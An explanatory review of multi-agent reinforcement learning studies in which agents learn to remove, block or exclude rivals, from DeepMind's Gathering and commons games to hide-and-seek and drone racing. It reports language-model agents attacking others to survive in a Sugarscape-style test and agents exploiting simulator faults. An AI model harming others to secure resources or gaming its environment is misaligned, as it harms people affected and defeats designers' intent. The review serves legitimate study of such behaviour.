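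DeepMind is a laboratory, and the agents in Gathering were small networks that began by moving at random. ScienceAlert mistakenly described "DeepMind" as a single AI system, the same one that had beaten the best human players at Go.

Both outlets also reported that cleverer agents were more aggressive, which HuffPost UK presented as a general rule. Both described Wolfpack as a game that rewarded cooperation, but neither mentioned that agents with larger networks cooperated more in it. Readers could therefore conclude that intelligence causes aggression and that a suitable reward can restrain it. The researchers instead concluded that greater capacity can increase either cooperation or defection, depending on which takes more skill.

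Some coverage was more careful. Business Standard's *Google just found the question it can't answer* reported the effect of network size in both games and the researchers' explanation for it, although it called the Gathering result "rather chilling". It also quoted Leibo's view that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment.

Wolfpack is a counterexample to the general rule, but it doesn't show that more capable agents avoid violence. A wolf that defects denies its partner a share of a reward, which is much milder than removing a rival from the game. The Gathering result still holds for similar games, where attacking a rival is advantageous and takes more skill than leaving it alone.

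The technology writer Mike Loukides had the opposite complaint. In *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay* (2017), he argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, since nobody should be surprised when a program fires lasers in a game that allows it. He was right that the agents had no moral reason not to shoot. But all the agents had the same beam, and some used it much more than others. The experiment examined why, and one of the answers, the effect of network size, was not obvious from the rules.

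### Shots as a measure of aggression

The paper's results for Gathering depend on treating shots as a sign that an agent is trying to remove its rival. Leibo and colleagues call the rate of fire a proxy for the tendency to defect, but an agent's rate of fire may not reflect that tendency.

Rate of fire is an imperfect measure of aggression, partly because it depends on aim. Suppose two agents each remove a rival once in 100 steps of shared play. One needs two shots to land the two required hits, and the other needs ten. Their rates of fire are 0.02 and 0.10 shots per step, so the less accurate agent looks five times as aggressive, although both rivals spend the same time out of the game. Random moves also add some noise to the rate. Late in training, an agent still picked one of the eight actions at random on one step in ten, so roughly one step in 80 was a random shot.

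Counting removals as well as shots would help with both problems and with interpreting the effect of network size. If larger networks aim better, they need fewer shots per removal, so their higher rate of fire would understate how much more often they remove their rivals.

A count of shots also doesn't show why an agent fires. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) gives an example from Harvest, a related game for larger groups in which overpicking slows the growth of apples. Gao and Ventresca linked the agents in networks and gave each a bonus when its neighbours collected apples. In most five-agent networks, at least one of the best-connected agents was among the two most frequent shooters, even though these agents tended to collect the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that such agents were protecting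 their neighbours' supply by shooting those who picked too much, and class this as cooperation.

In a star-shaped network, where one central agent is linked to all the others, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents shot indiscriminately to get apples for themselves. Frequent shooting could therefore be a sign of either cooperation or defection in the same game.

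This explanation doesn't apply to Gathering, where apples grow back after a fixed time however many the players pick, so an agent can't protect the supply by shooting. An agent may still fire at a peaceful rival to take its apples or at a dangerous one to avoid being removed, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. The payoff tables give better evidence on motive because they compare the payoff from shooting against each kind of rival, although they have the problems with sorting and unfamiliar partners described above.

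The experiment also had only two players, so a shooter never had to share the benefit with other survivors.

### Later uses of the game

Later researchers have used Gathering mainly to study other questions. Lanctot and colleagues used their version to study how policies perform with unfamiliar partners, and Wang and colleagues used theirs to train an agent that matches its opponent's level of cooperation. Neither group repeated the original comparison of respawn and removal times, so these papers don't independently confirm that scarcity leads to more shooting.

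A recent version replaces small neural networks with programs written by large language models. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a program for playing Gathering. Ten copies of each program played together on a large map. Apples came back after 25 steps, and two hits removed a player for 25 steps. Each model used the results to revise its program three times, with instructions to maximise the reward per agent.

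In some runs, the language model received only the average reward. In others, it also received measures of how efficiently the group collected apples, how equally it shared them, how long the supply lasted and how many players stayed in the game. With these extra measures, Gallego found programs that divided the map into territories and never fired, whereas with the reward alone he found programs with elaborate combat routines that wasted moves.

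The extra information made little difference to the number of apples collected. With Gemini, the ten players together collected 4.59 apples per step with the information and 4.58 without it. With Claude, they collected 3.53 with it and 3.47 without it. A hand-written program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected only 1.29, so refraining from shooting was not enough to do well. Much of the better programs' advantage probably came from keeping the players out of each other's way.

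Gallego's result doesn't test the 2017 finding that more capable agents shoot more in Gathering, because Gallego also changed the incentive. A language model can write a program that aims, but here all ten players ran the same program, and the model wrote it to raise their average reward. When one copy removed another to take its apples, the average gained nothing from the transfer and fell by whatever the fight wasted. A test of the 2017 finding would have to give each player its own program and reward it only for its own apples.

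## Driving many rivals away from a shared resource

Players in Gathering can't ruin the orchard, because every apple they pick grows back after a fixed time. But in a fishery, next year's catch depends on how many fish are left this year. A fishery is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep anyone out and that it shrinks as people use it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built an orchard that works like a fishery and trained a dozen agents in it.

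### An orchard that can die out

In this game, the chance that an apple grows back at any step depends on how many other apples lie within two squares of the spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The waits are calculated from the chances of regrowth, assuming nobody picks the neighbouring apples in the meantime. Once agents pick every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends and the orchard resets.

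An agent alone in the orchard benefits from leaving some apples, because it will collect whatever grows around them. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest almost as well as possible. In a group, another agent may take an apple moments after the first agent leaves it. The agent that picks the apple gets the full benefit but bears only part of the loss from slower growth, so all of them have a reason to pick too much. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

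Each agent also has a "time-out beam" five squares wide. One hit removes a rival for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the shooter loses picking time while it chases and aims.

In the simple orchard model described earlier, a shot raises the shooter's score only if N > k(n − 1), because all the survivors share the benefit. With 12 agents (n) and a removal of 25 steps (N), the shooter would have to aim in fewer than 2.3 steps (k), so shooting seems unlikely to raise its score. But shooting takes less time in the commons game, where one hit is enough to remove a rival and the wide beam needs little aiming. The benefit is also more local than in the model. If the shooter removes a rival that is about to strip the patch where the shooter is picking, the shooter keeps most of the apples it saves, and those apples help more apples grow.

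### Four measures of a group

The agents were independent learners with nearly the same small Q-networks as in Gathering. Individual returns were a poor guide to what was happening, because every agent could get better at picking while all of them collected less. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the whole group, averaging each over episodes. Below, n is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the undiscounted sum of agent i's rewards.

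- **Efficiency:** U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T. This is the group's total reward per step.
- **Equality:** E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ). This is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.
- **Sustainability:** S = Σᵢ tᵢ / n, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards.
- **Peace:** P = (nT − X) / T, where X adds up the steps that all agents spend in time-out. This is the average number of agents in play.

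If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, the differences add up to 40 because the formula counts the pair in both orders. E is then 1 − 40/160, or 0.75. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, E is 1/12. A group that picks steadily for 1,000 steps has an S of about 500, but S is only about 100 if the group empties the orchard at a steady pace by step 200. If twelve agents take a total of four hits every 100 steps, one agent is missing on average and P is 11.

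Sustainability measures when the agents collect apples, not how many apples remain, so a group that picks very little can score as well as one that manages a large harvest. Peace is a better measure of removal than the rate of fire in Gathering, because missed shots don't affect it.

### Plenty, collapse and conflict

The orchard stayed full for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever they ran into, slowly enough for apples to keep growing. Firing gained them nothing while apples were plentiful, and they soon learned not to do it. Perolat and colleagues call this phase naivety.

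Meanwhile, the agents were learning to head for the densest patches, and by around episode 900 they were good enough at it to destroy the orchard. The researchers call this second phase tragedy. At its low point, the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had by moving at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents discovered that tagging a rival in a nearly empty orchard saved apples for themselves. They then learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Perolat and colleagues call this phase maturity. They attribute the recovery to time-outs, which leave fewer agents picking apples, so the rest can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the supply.

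To check this, the researchers repeated the training without the beam. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. The beam therefore helped preserve the apples, but the comparison doesn't show that this was only because fewer agents were harvesting at once. Agents might also have spread out to avoid each other's beams, which would have spared the apples in crowded patches. A run that removed agents at random for the same total time would help separate the two explanations.

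### One armed agent among twelve

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to use the beam to keep the others out of a particular part of the map. It moved around a smaller area than the others and collected more apples per episode. The unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map, while the armed agent generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory.

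Because its beam shut out the other agents, the armed agent was in much the same position as the single agent on the small map. An apple it left alone would probably still be there later, along with any that had grown nearby, so waiting became worth more than picking everything at once.

Perolat and colleagues had given this agent alone an advantage. They then let all twelve agents fire and varied the map instead. The standard map had walled regions with one entrance each. One variant packed the apples in one region more closely, so they grew back faster there. Another added two entrances to each region, and a third had no interior walls. Equality was lower on maps where agents could exclude one another more easily, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples.

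In these runs, excluding rivals gave the early leader a lasting advantage only when one walled region was richer than the others. When the regions were equally productive, the advantage eventually disappeared. Learning first gave no such advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no interior walls.

### How far exclusion protects the resource

Removing rivals helped the orchard, but the agents removed more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues showed this with a Schelling diagram, which plots the return from each of two choices against the number of players making one of them. They mixed policies that tagged with policies that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture, so an agent had a reason to tag regardless of what the others did. Yet the average return was highest when seven players did not tag. If every player follows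 its own interest, they all tag and the group collects less than it could.

The diagram also shows how non-taggers affected the other agents. Early in training, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone else's return, presumably because it left more agents picking apples. Later, once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers, who had to share apples with the newcomer because only taggers could keep it away.

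Later work describes a worse outcome on open maps. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a collection of games for testing how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners, including a sixteen-player version of the commons game. They write that selfish agents in open orchards were already known to exhaust the apples, whereas agents in walled rooms learn to shoot invaders in the corridor and then harvest sustainably. The recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw on their open map may have depended on their settings. In the Melting Pot version, an apple's chance of growing back is at most 0.025 per step, a quarter of the earlier maximum, so a brief drop in the number of pickers would bring back fewer apples.

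Even walls help only if the agents can guard the rooms they enclose. In another version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together and trust each other not to overpick. Leibo and colleagues found it hard to get current agents to learn to do this. To create reliable partners for their tests, they penalised some agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Those agents came to treat the line as a wall, which gave each of them half a room to guard alone.

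### Killing for food in MAgent

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented software for training hundreds to millions of agents at once. One of its demonstrations was also a gathering game, but the agents could kill one another. They learned to rush for the food first and to attack each other when two came close.

The paper does not make it entirely clear whether killing itself earned a reward. It describes a dilemma between getting reward directly by eating and killing other agents to monopolise the food. This probably means that killing increased reward only through the extra food, but it could also mean that eating and killing each earned reward.

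The code's documentation suggests that the 2017 demonstration probably didn't reward agents for killing each other. The original repository, geek-ai's *MAgent*, now directs users to a maintained version, whose rewards are listed in Farama Foundation's *Gather*. An agent earns 5 for eating a piece of food, which takes several attacks, and 0.5 for each attack on it. It loses 0.1 for any attack, 1 for dying and 0.01 at every step. The list has no reward for killing another agent. According to the Farama Foundation, the underlying software has a separate setting for rewarding kills, so a designer could have added such a reward. However, the 2017 demonstration's settings may have differed from those of the maintained version.

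With these rewards, a kill is worthwhile even if it brings the attacker very little extra food. A piece of food takes five attacks, so it is worth about 5 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 7. Killing another agent takes one attack and carries a penalty of 0.1. If a kill raises the attacker's chance of getting one more piece of food by 2 percentage points, the attacker gains 0.14 on average, which exceeds the penalty. Striking first also protects the attacker, because its rival could kill it with a single attack.

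In Zheng and colleagues' main method, all the agents shared one network, with a small adjustment for each agent's identity. The killers and their victims therefore had nearly the same policy, but they still fought because each agent received its own reward.

The demonstration shows that the behaviour can arise in a very large group. Zheng and colleagues describe what the agents did, but do not report how often they killed or how this changed with the amount of food.

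### Removal for the rest of the game

In the Melting Pot game Territory, nine players earn reward by claiming blocks that also serve as walls. Once a block has been claimed for 100 steps, it starts rewarding its owner at random times, about once every 100 steps. Players also have a beam that can destroy blocks or remove other players. A removed player never returns, and all of its blocks become unclaimed.

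This makes an early removal far more valuable than a late one. Suppose an agent removes a rival at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and immediately claims ten of its blocks. They become active at step 200 and produce reward about 80 times before the episode ends. If the removal happens at step 800, they produce reward about 10 times. The attacker can also take over blocks that its rival had spent time claiming, which doesn't happen in Gathering.

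One version of Territory starts the players in separate rooms, so an obvious way to divide the space peacefully is for each player to keep its own room. A player can break through the walls to claim more, but this permanently destroys blocks and leaves its own room undefended, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade. Leibo and colleagues warn that one greedy player can start a conflict that leaves everybody worse off.

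One test puts a single aggressor among eight players from the group under test. The aggressor had trained alongside other agents and received no special reward of its own, so its behaviour didn't require a bonus for attacking, though the agents it trained with may have mattered a great deal. The researchers chose it to be a difficult visitor, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces aggressors.

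In another test, copies of one policy control every player in Territory. Leibo and colleagues expect overly aggressive policies to do very badly here, because each copy faces eight others as aggressive as itself. In a revised version of the game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a claim yields reward after 25 steps instead of 100. Removal is still permanent and takes two hits, so agents can still gain by removing a rival and still risk a general fight.

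### Rivals that give way

An agent doesn't have to remove a rival that reliably gives way. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a version of Chicken for groups of six. In each episode, the agents meet in random pairs, and each sees only which opponent it faces. Each then plays "hawk" (fight for the prize) or "dove" (yield). A hawk gets 5 against a dove, which gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10.

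These payoffs turn a small difference between two agents into a lasting one. If an opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p on average and playing dove earns −2p. Hawk earns more only if p is below 5/13, about 0.38. An agent that meets a more aggressive opponent therefore learns to yield, which gives the opponent more reason to keep fighting.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents, and stable hierarchies emerged in which each agent dominated some opponents and yielded to others. The groups settled on 248 different hierarchies. All but 17 of these were linear, like a pecking order among hens. The other 17 contained cycles in which A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A. Every agent started with the same abilities, so its rank depended on chance events during training. When the researchers made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents,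 the dominance relationships weakened.

The hierarchies could also persist after some of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues placed two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones. The newcomers usually learned the ranks of the four agents they replaced. A median of 80% of the relationships among them matched the original ones, compared with about half expected by chance. A newcomer that challenged an agent above it usually got −10 instead of −2, so the trained agents taught it its rank by continuing to play hawk.

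This inequality comes partly from the game's design. A hawk and a dove earn 3 together, while two doves earn nothing, so the pair does better if one of them dominates. Taking turns would give each agent 1.5 on average, but agents that see only their opponent's identity can't keep track of whose turn it is. The experiment shows that learners can settle a conflict without removing anyone, though the losers may still go without the resource. It doesn't show that they would choose a hierarchy if a fairer arrangement were available.

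### Language models competing to survive

The agents described so far all learned from repeated play. A language model can play such a game without being trained on it, and its behaviour then depends on its earlier training and its instructions. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for food on a grid.

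The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The prompt set no goal, but it stated that agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. Unlike the agents in Gathering, the models didn't have to discover by chance that they could remove rivals.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still cost 1 unit per step, so an early attack could roughly double the attacker's remaining life. Masumori and Ikegami also repeated the test with one extra sentence, which told the model that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the share of trials with an attack:

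| Model | Original prompt | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials under the original prompt and in every trial with the extra sentence. Some attackers announced what they were doing. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

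These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and prompt, too few for precise estimates. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-4o and the models that never attacked. Emergence World (2026), a company's demonstration with language-model agents, also had few runs, so it can't make up for the small samples.

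Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that models pick up from human writing, and say that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't fit either claim well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in half the trials. In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned them that entering it would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction every time, although it had killed to stay alive in half the scarcity trials.

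A simpler explanation is that each model did what seemed appropriate to the situation in its prompt. A prompt about dying agents that can kill for energy resembles many survival stories, and mentioning a game may suggest a different kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. But every version still included attacking as an option, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have looked for a way to remove a rival without being given one.

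## Blocking and pinning opponents in simulated physics

Designers gave most of the agents described so far a beam or an attack command. In a simulation with weight and friction, an agent may have only its limbs and nearby objects, so it has to learn both that holding a rival down is useful and how to do it.

### Creatures competing for a cube

In 1994, Karl Sims published an experiment in which virtual creatures competed for a cube. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks driven by a small control network, and evolution shaped both the body and the network. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and after eight simulated seconds Sims's program scored them by how close they were to it. If d₁ is the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on the first creature, and d₂ is the same distance for the second, the first creature's score is

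f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

The second creature's score has the two distances swapped, so the scores always add up to 2. The formula simplifies to f₁ = 2 / (1 + d₁/d₂), so the score depends only on the ratio of the distances. A creature gains as much by doubling its opponent's distance as by halving its own.

Suppose both creatures are 1 unit from the centre, so each scores 1. If the first shoves the second back to 3 units, the first creature's score rises to 1.5, although it is no closer to the cube. To gain as much by approaching, it would have to get within a third of a unit of the centre, and the cube may be in the way. Sims intended the formula to reward keeping an opponent away, but he let the methods evolve.

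He usually kept populations of 300. The best fifth of each generation survived and produced altered offspring, with higher scorers producing more. Most runs had two species, and each creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation. These opponents, unlike the rival programs in the earlier orchard examples, did not compete for the same places in the next generation. A creature benefited from shoving its opponent only because its own score included the opponent's distance.

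Some creatures evolved to push their opponents away, and others covered the cube with their bodies so their opponents couldn't reach it. One large creature nudged the cube aside and then pinned its smaller opponent down. Another, shaped like an arm, jabbed at its opponent before curling round the cube.

Sims noted that most creatures behaved much the same whatever their opponents did. One crab-like creature, for example, walked past the cube and on over its opponent. Some of the shoving may have been a side effect of how a creature moved, which evolution kept because it helped the creature win. When Sims matched the best creatures from different runs against each other, the overall winner concentrated on the cube, batting it aside with one arm and catching it with the other. He described selected examples and did not count how often creatures blocked or pinned each other.

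Sims also had to stop taller creatures from winning by falling onto the cube, so he made them start further back. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims says the film of the creatures includes outtakes in which they found unexpected ways to cheat.

### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

Bansal and colleagues gave their agents fixed body designs and trained them with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The "ant" has four legs and eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 17 powered joints. The agents trained in pairs on four games, each of which ended with a large reward for the winner. In the table, "interference" means any obstruction of the opponent or its ball.

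| Game | Reward at the end | Interference the rules required | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | 1,000 for arriving first, −1,000 for the other runner; −1,000 each if neither arrives | None | Ants blocked and toppled each other; humanoids mostly dodged |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner: 1,000 for getting through, −1,000 for failing. Blocker: −1,000 if the runner gets through; otherwise 1,000 if still standing, 0 if not | Blocking the runner | Blockers raised a hand; runners ducked under it |
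| Sumo | 1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a loss or a draw | Knocking the opponent down or out of the ring | Humanoids butted with their heads, charged and sidestepped |
| Kick and Defend | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, with extra rewards for the goalkeeper | Blocking the ball | Goalkeepers used their hands and legs; kickers feinted |

Run to Goal was the only game in which agents learned to interfere with their opponents when the rules didn't require it. An ant that toppled its opponent still had to reach its own goal, because staying where it was scored −1,000, the same as losing.

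The humanoids had the same incentive to topple their opponents, but they mostly avoided each other and ran. When they collided, they tried to recover their balance. A likely reason is that a two-legged runner risks falling in any collision, while a four-legged one can trip its opponent with one leg and stay up. Whether agents learn to remove a rival may therefore depend on their bodies as well as the reward.

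In the other three games, the rules called for interference but did not specify the method. Sumo has no specific reward for head-butting, for instance. The goalkeeper's reward was more specific. A successful goalkeeper earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found that these bonuses made its defending look more realistic.

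Their evidence for these behaviours comes mainly from watching the trained agents. They report that different runs often produced somewhat different behaviour, but they don't report how often ants toppled each other or how many races the ants won that way.

### A temporary reward for moving

A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. A humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it can reach a goal or push anyone out of a ring, so it would almost never win by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the agents a second reward at every step for basic movement, and gradually withdrew it. The reward at step t was

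rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R if t is the last step, and αₜsₜ otherwise

where sₜ is the movement reward, R is the result of the game and αₜ is a weight that falls steadily to 0 as training goes on. When α is 0.5, a win counts for 500 and each step earns half the usual movement reward. The weight reached 0 after 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend, so the movement reward typically lasted for only the first 10–15% of training.

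What the agents can be said to have discovered depends on what this early reward already encouraged. In Run to Goal, it rewarded agents for speed, staying upright and getting nearer to their own goals. It had no term for the opponent's position and included a small penalty for impacts, so it gave the ants no reason to topple each other. In You Shall Not Pass, however, the designers encouraged blocking from the start, because the blocker earned more the further the runner was from its goal.

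Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the movement reward throughout. In Sumo, these agents learned to stand up and move towards the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with a temporary movement reward clearly beat them. Agents needed the movement reward to learn to walk, but they learned to fight effectively only after winning became the sole basis for reward.

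### Practising against older opponents

Bansal and colleagues also studied how far back to go when choosing earlier versions as opponents. They trained Sumo agents with four different ranges and then had those agents fight each other.

Humanoids did best when they trained against opponents from the most recent half of training. They won 63% of their fights on average, compared with 35% for humanoids trained against opponents from the whole history and 25% for those trained against only the newest version. Ants did best with the whole history, winning 50%, compared with 34% with only the newest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a worthwhile opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over by itself within a few steps, so its opponent learns little.

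Even when they also faced old versions of their opponents, agents that trained for a very long time became too specialised in beating their own opponent and did worse against agents from other runs. Training three policies together, each against the others as well as itself, produced much stronger humanoids but made little difference to ants. Later researchers exploited such weaknesses to make trained humanoids collapse without touching them.

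An agent trained against opponents that try to knock it down also learns to stay up. Bansal and colleagues tested a humanoid trained in Sumo by removing its opponent and pushing it with simulated wind. At the weakest force, it stood for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95.

### Hide-and-seek

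*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a longer contest of this kind, run at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The reward depends only on who can see whom. At each step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, or for stopping another agent from using one.

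A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders a head start, and no agent receives any reward during that time. A hider that locks a ramp on the first step therefore waits 96 steps for any benefit. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away still counts for about 83% of its full value.

The two teams went through six phases:

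| Phase | What changed | Total games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag ramps to the forts and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
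| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes before building their fort | Later still |

These counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues report that, with their default network, ramp defence appeared after 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours.

In ramp defence, the hiders disable the seekers without touching them. They lock the ramps during their head start, when the seekers can't respond. The seekers can still run around afterwards, but they can't get over the walls, so they can't score while the fort stays closed. In a simpler arena where ramps couldn't be locked, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors with boxes, with the same result.

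Seekers couldn't move a locked ramp, but they could still climb it. They learned to bring a box to the ramp, step from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase.

### How one strategy creates the next

Hide-and-seek shows how an autocurriculum develops. At first, hiders gain nothing by locking ramps, because no seeker knows how to use one, and seekers have no use for ramps until the hiders build forts. Each team's new skill gives the other team a reason to learn another, so training produces behaviour that would have earned nothing at the start. The designers wrote one rule about visibility and did not specify the six tasks.

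The rules also stay the same throughout, so agents can discover a way to disable opponents long after the game had seemed settled. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence, and tests run between the two would have shown no sign of it.

Such a sequence may stop or never start. In one of Sims's runs, one species found a good way to take the cube early and the other never learned to counter it. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues got only two phases when they removed the walls and used one hider and one seeker. The hider ran away and used boxes as shields. Agents trained on small batches of experience never learned ramp defence. Baker and colleagues also thought the six phases were probably all the game allowed.

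One network controlled both teams, with each agent acting on its own observations, so this was self-play in the strict sense. When every agent had its own network, the same six phases emerged but took more games, so the sequence doesn't depend on one policy learning both sides.

The agents' skill with boxes was also narrower than the forts suggest, since an agent can become very good at shutting out seekers without learning to build barriers in general. When Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents to build a shelter around a cylinder, which seems close to what they had already been doing, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

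### Exploits and repairs

OpenAI acknowledged in its article about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. Dharna and colleagues retell how, in early versions where the arena had no outer boundary, hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that it meant the hiders would always win, but the technology site Packt Hub, which lists the same exploit with a box, reports that hiders learned it only in rare cases. The researchers repaired the game by adding walls around the arena and a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10.

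The hiders also exploited a fault in how the simulator handled walls. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the ramp passed through the wall and out of the arena. This was a more complete defence than locking the ramp, because the seekers could still climb a locked ramp but could neither retrieve nor climb one outside the arena.

Box surfing also depended on a flaw. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grab it and move it along. The hiders partly countered this by learning to lock the boxes, but teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked them all.

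### Boxing in the seekers

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a variant where hiders restrained the seekers directly. Fifty pieces of food lay around the middle of a walled room. Two seekers earned a reward of 3 for each piece either of them collected, and three hiders lost 3. The hiders had seven long boxes, and 100 steps to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. The hiders couldn't move for the last 60 of the 200 steps either, so any defence had to hold without their help.

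After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box once the others were out of the way. They used two boxes to make the trap secure. This completely surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. The trap had an advantage over a fort because enclosing two seekers takes much less building than enclosing food spread over most of a room.

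The hiders also received a small penalty for being near the walls after the preparation time, to keep them close to the food. They learned to trap the seekers with or without this penalty, but it changed how they did it. Without it, they took half as many steps to learn, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When the penalty applied throughout the game, they took twice as long to learn, and they stayed nearer the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

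### Racing drones

All of these contests took place in simulation. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, December 2025) reported similar behaviour in drones that trained in simulation and then raced in the real world. Two drones had to fly through a series of gates. Each had its own policy, and both learned at the same time.

A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its opponent and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost 2 points for crashing and received small penalties for contact and sharp turns. It earned nothing for flying fast, overtaking, blocking or making the other drone crash.

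A drone still benefited when its opponent crashed. On the track with six gates, a drone that led throughout earned a reward of 110 per lap before any deductions, while one that followed earned 30. Once its opponent was out of the race, the surviving drone could earn the higher reward just by finishing. Designers of car-racing agents have countered a similar incentive by penalizing collisions.

The drones learned to overtake and block, and they flew more slowly once their opponent had crashed. On the six-gate track, a drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. Its top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, and its speed through the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to caution, since the drone was now sure of the bonuses for leading as long as it didn't crash. Removing a rival in a race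 therefore has a second benefit, which is that the survivor no longer needs to take risks.

Other drone racers are rewarded at every step for progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues argue that this discourages blocking, because a drone that leaves the direct line to obstruct an opponent immediately loses reward. They never gave their drones such a reward, whereas Bansal and colleagues started with a movement reward and phased it out for much the same reason. On the six-gate track with obstacles, drones trained alone with the sparse reward failed to complete a single three-lap run in 50 attempts, while drones trained against a rival learned to race there.

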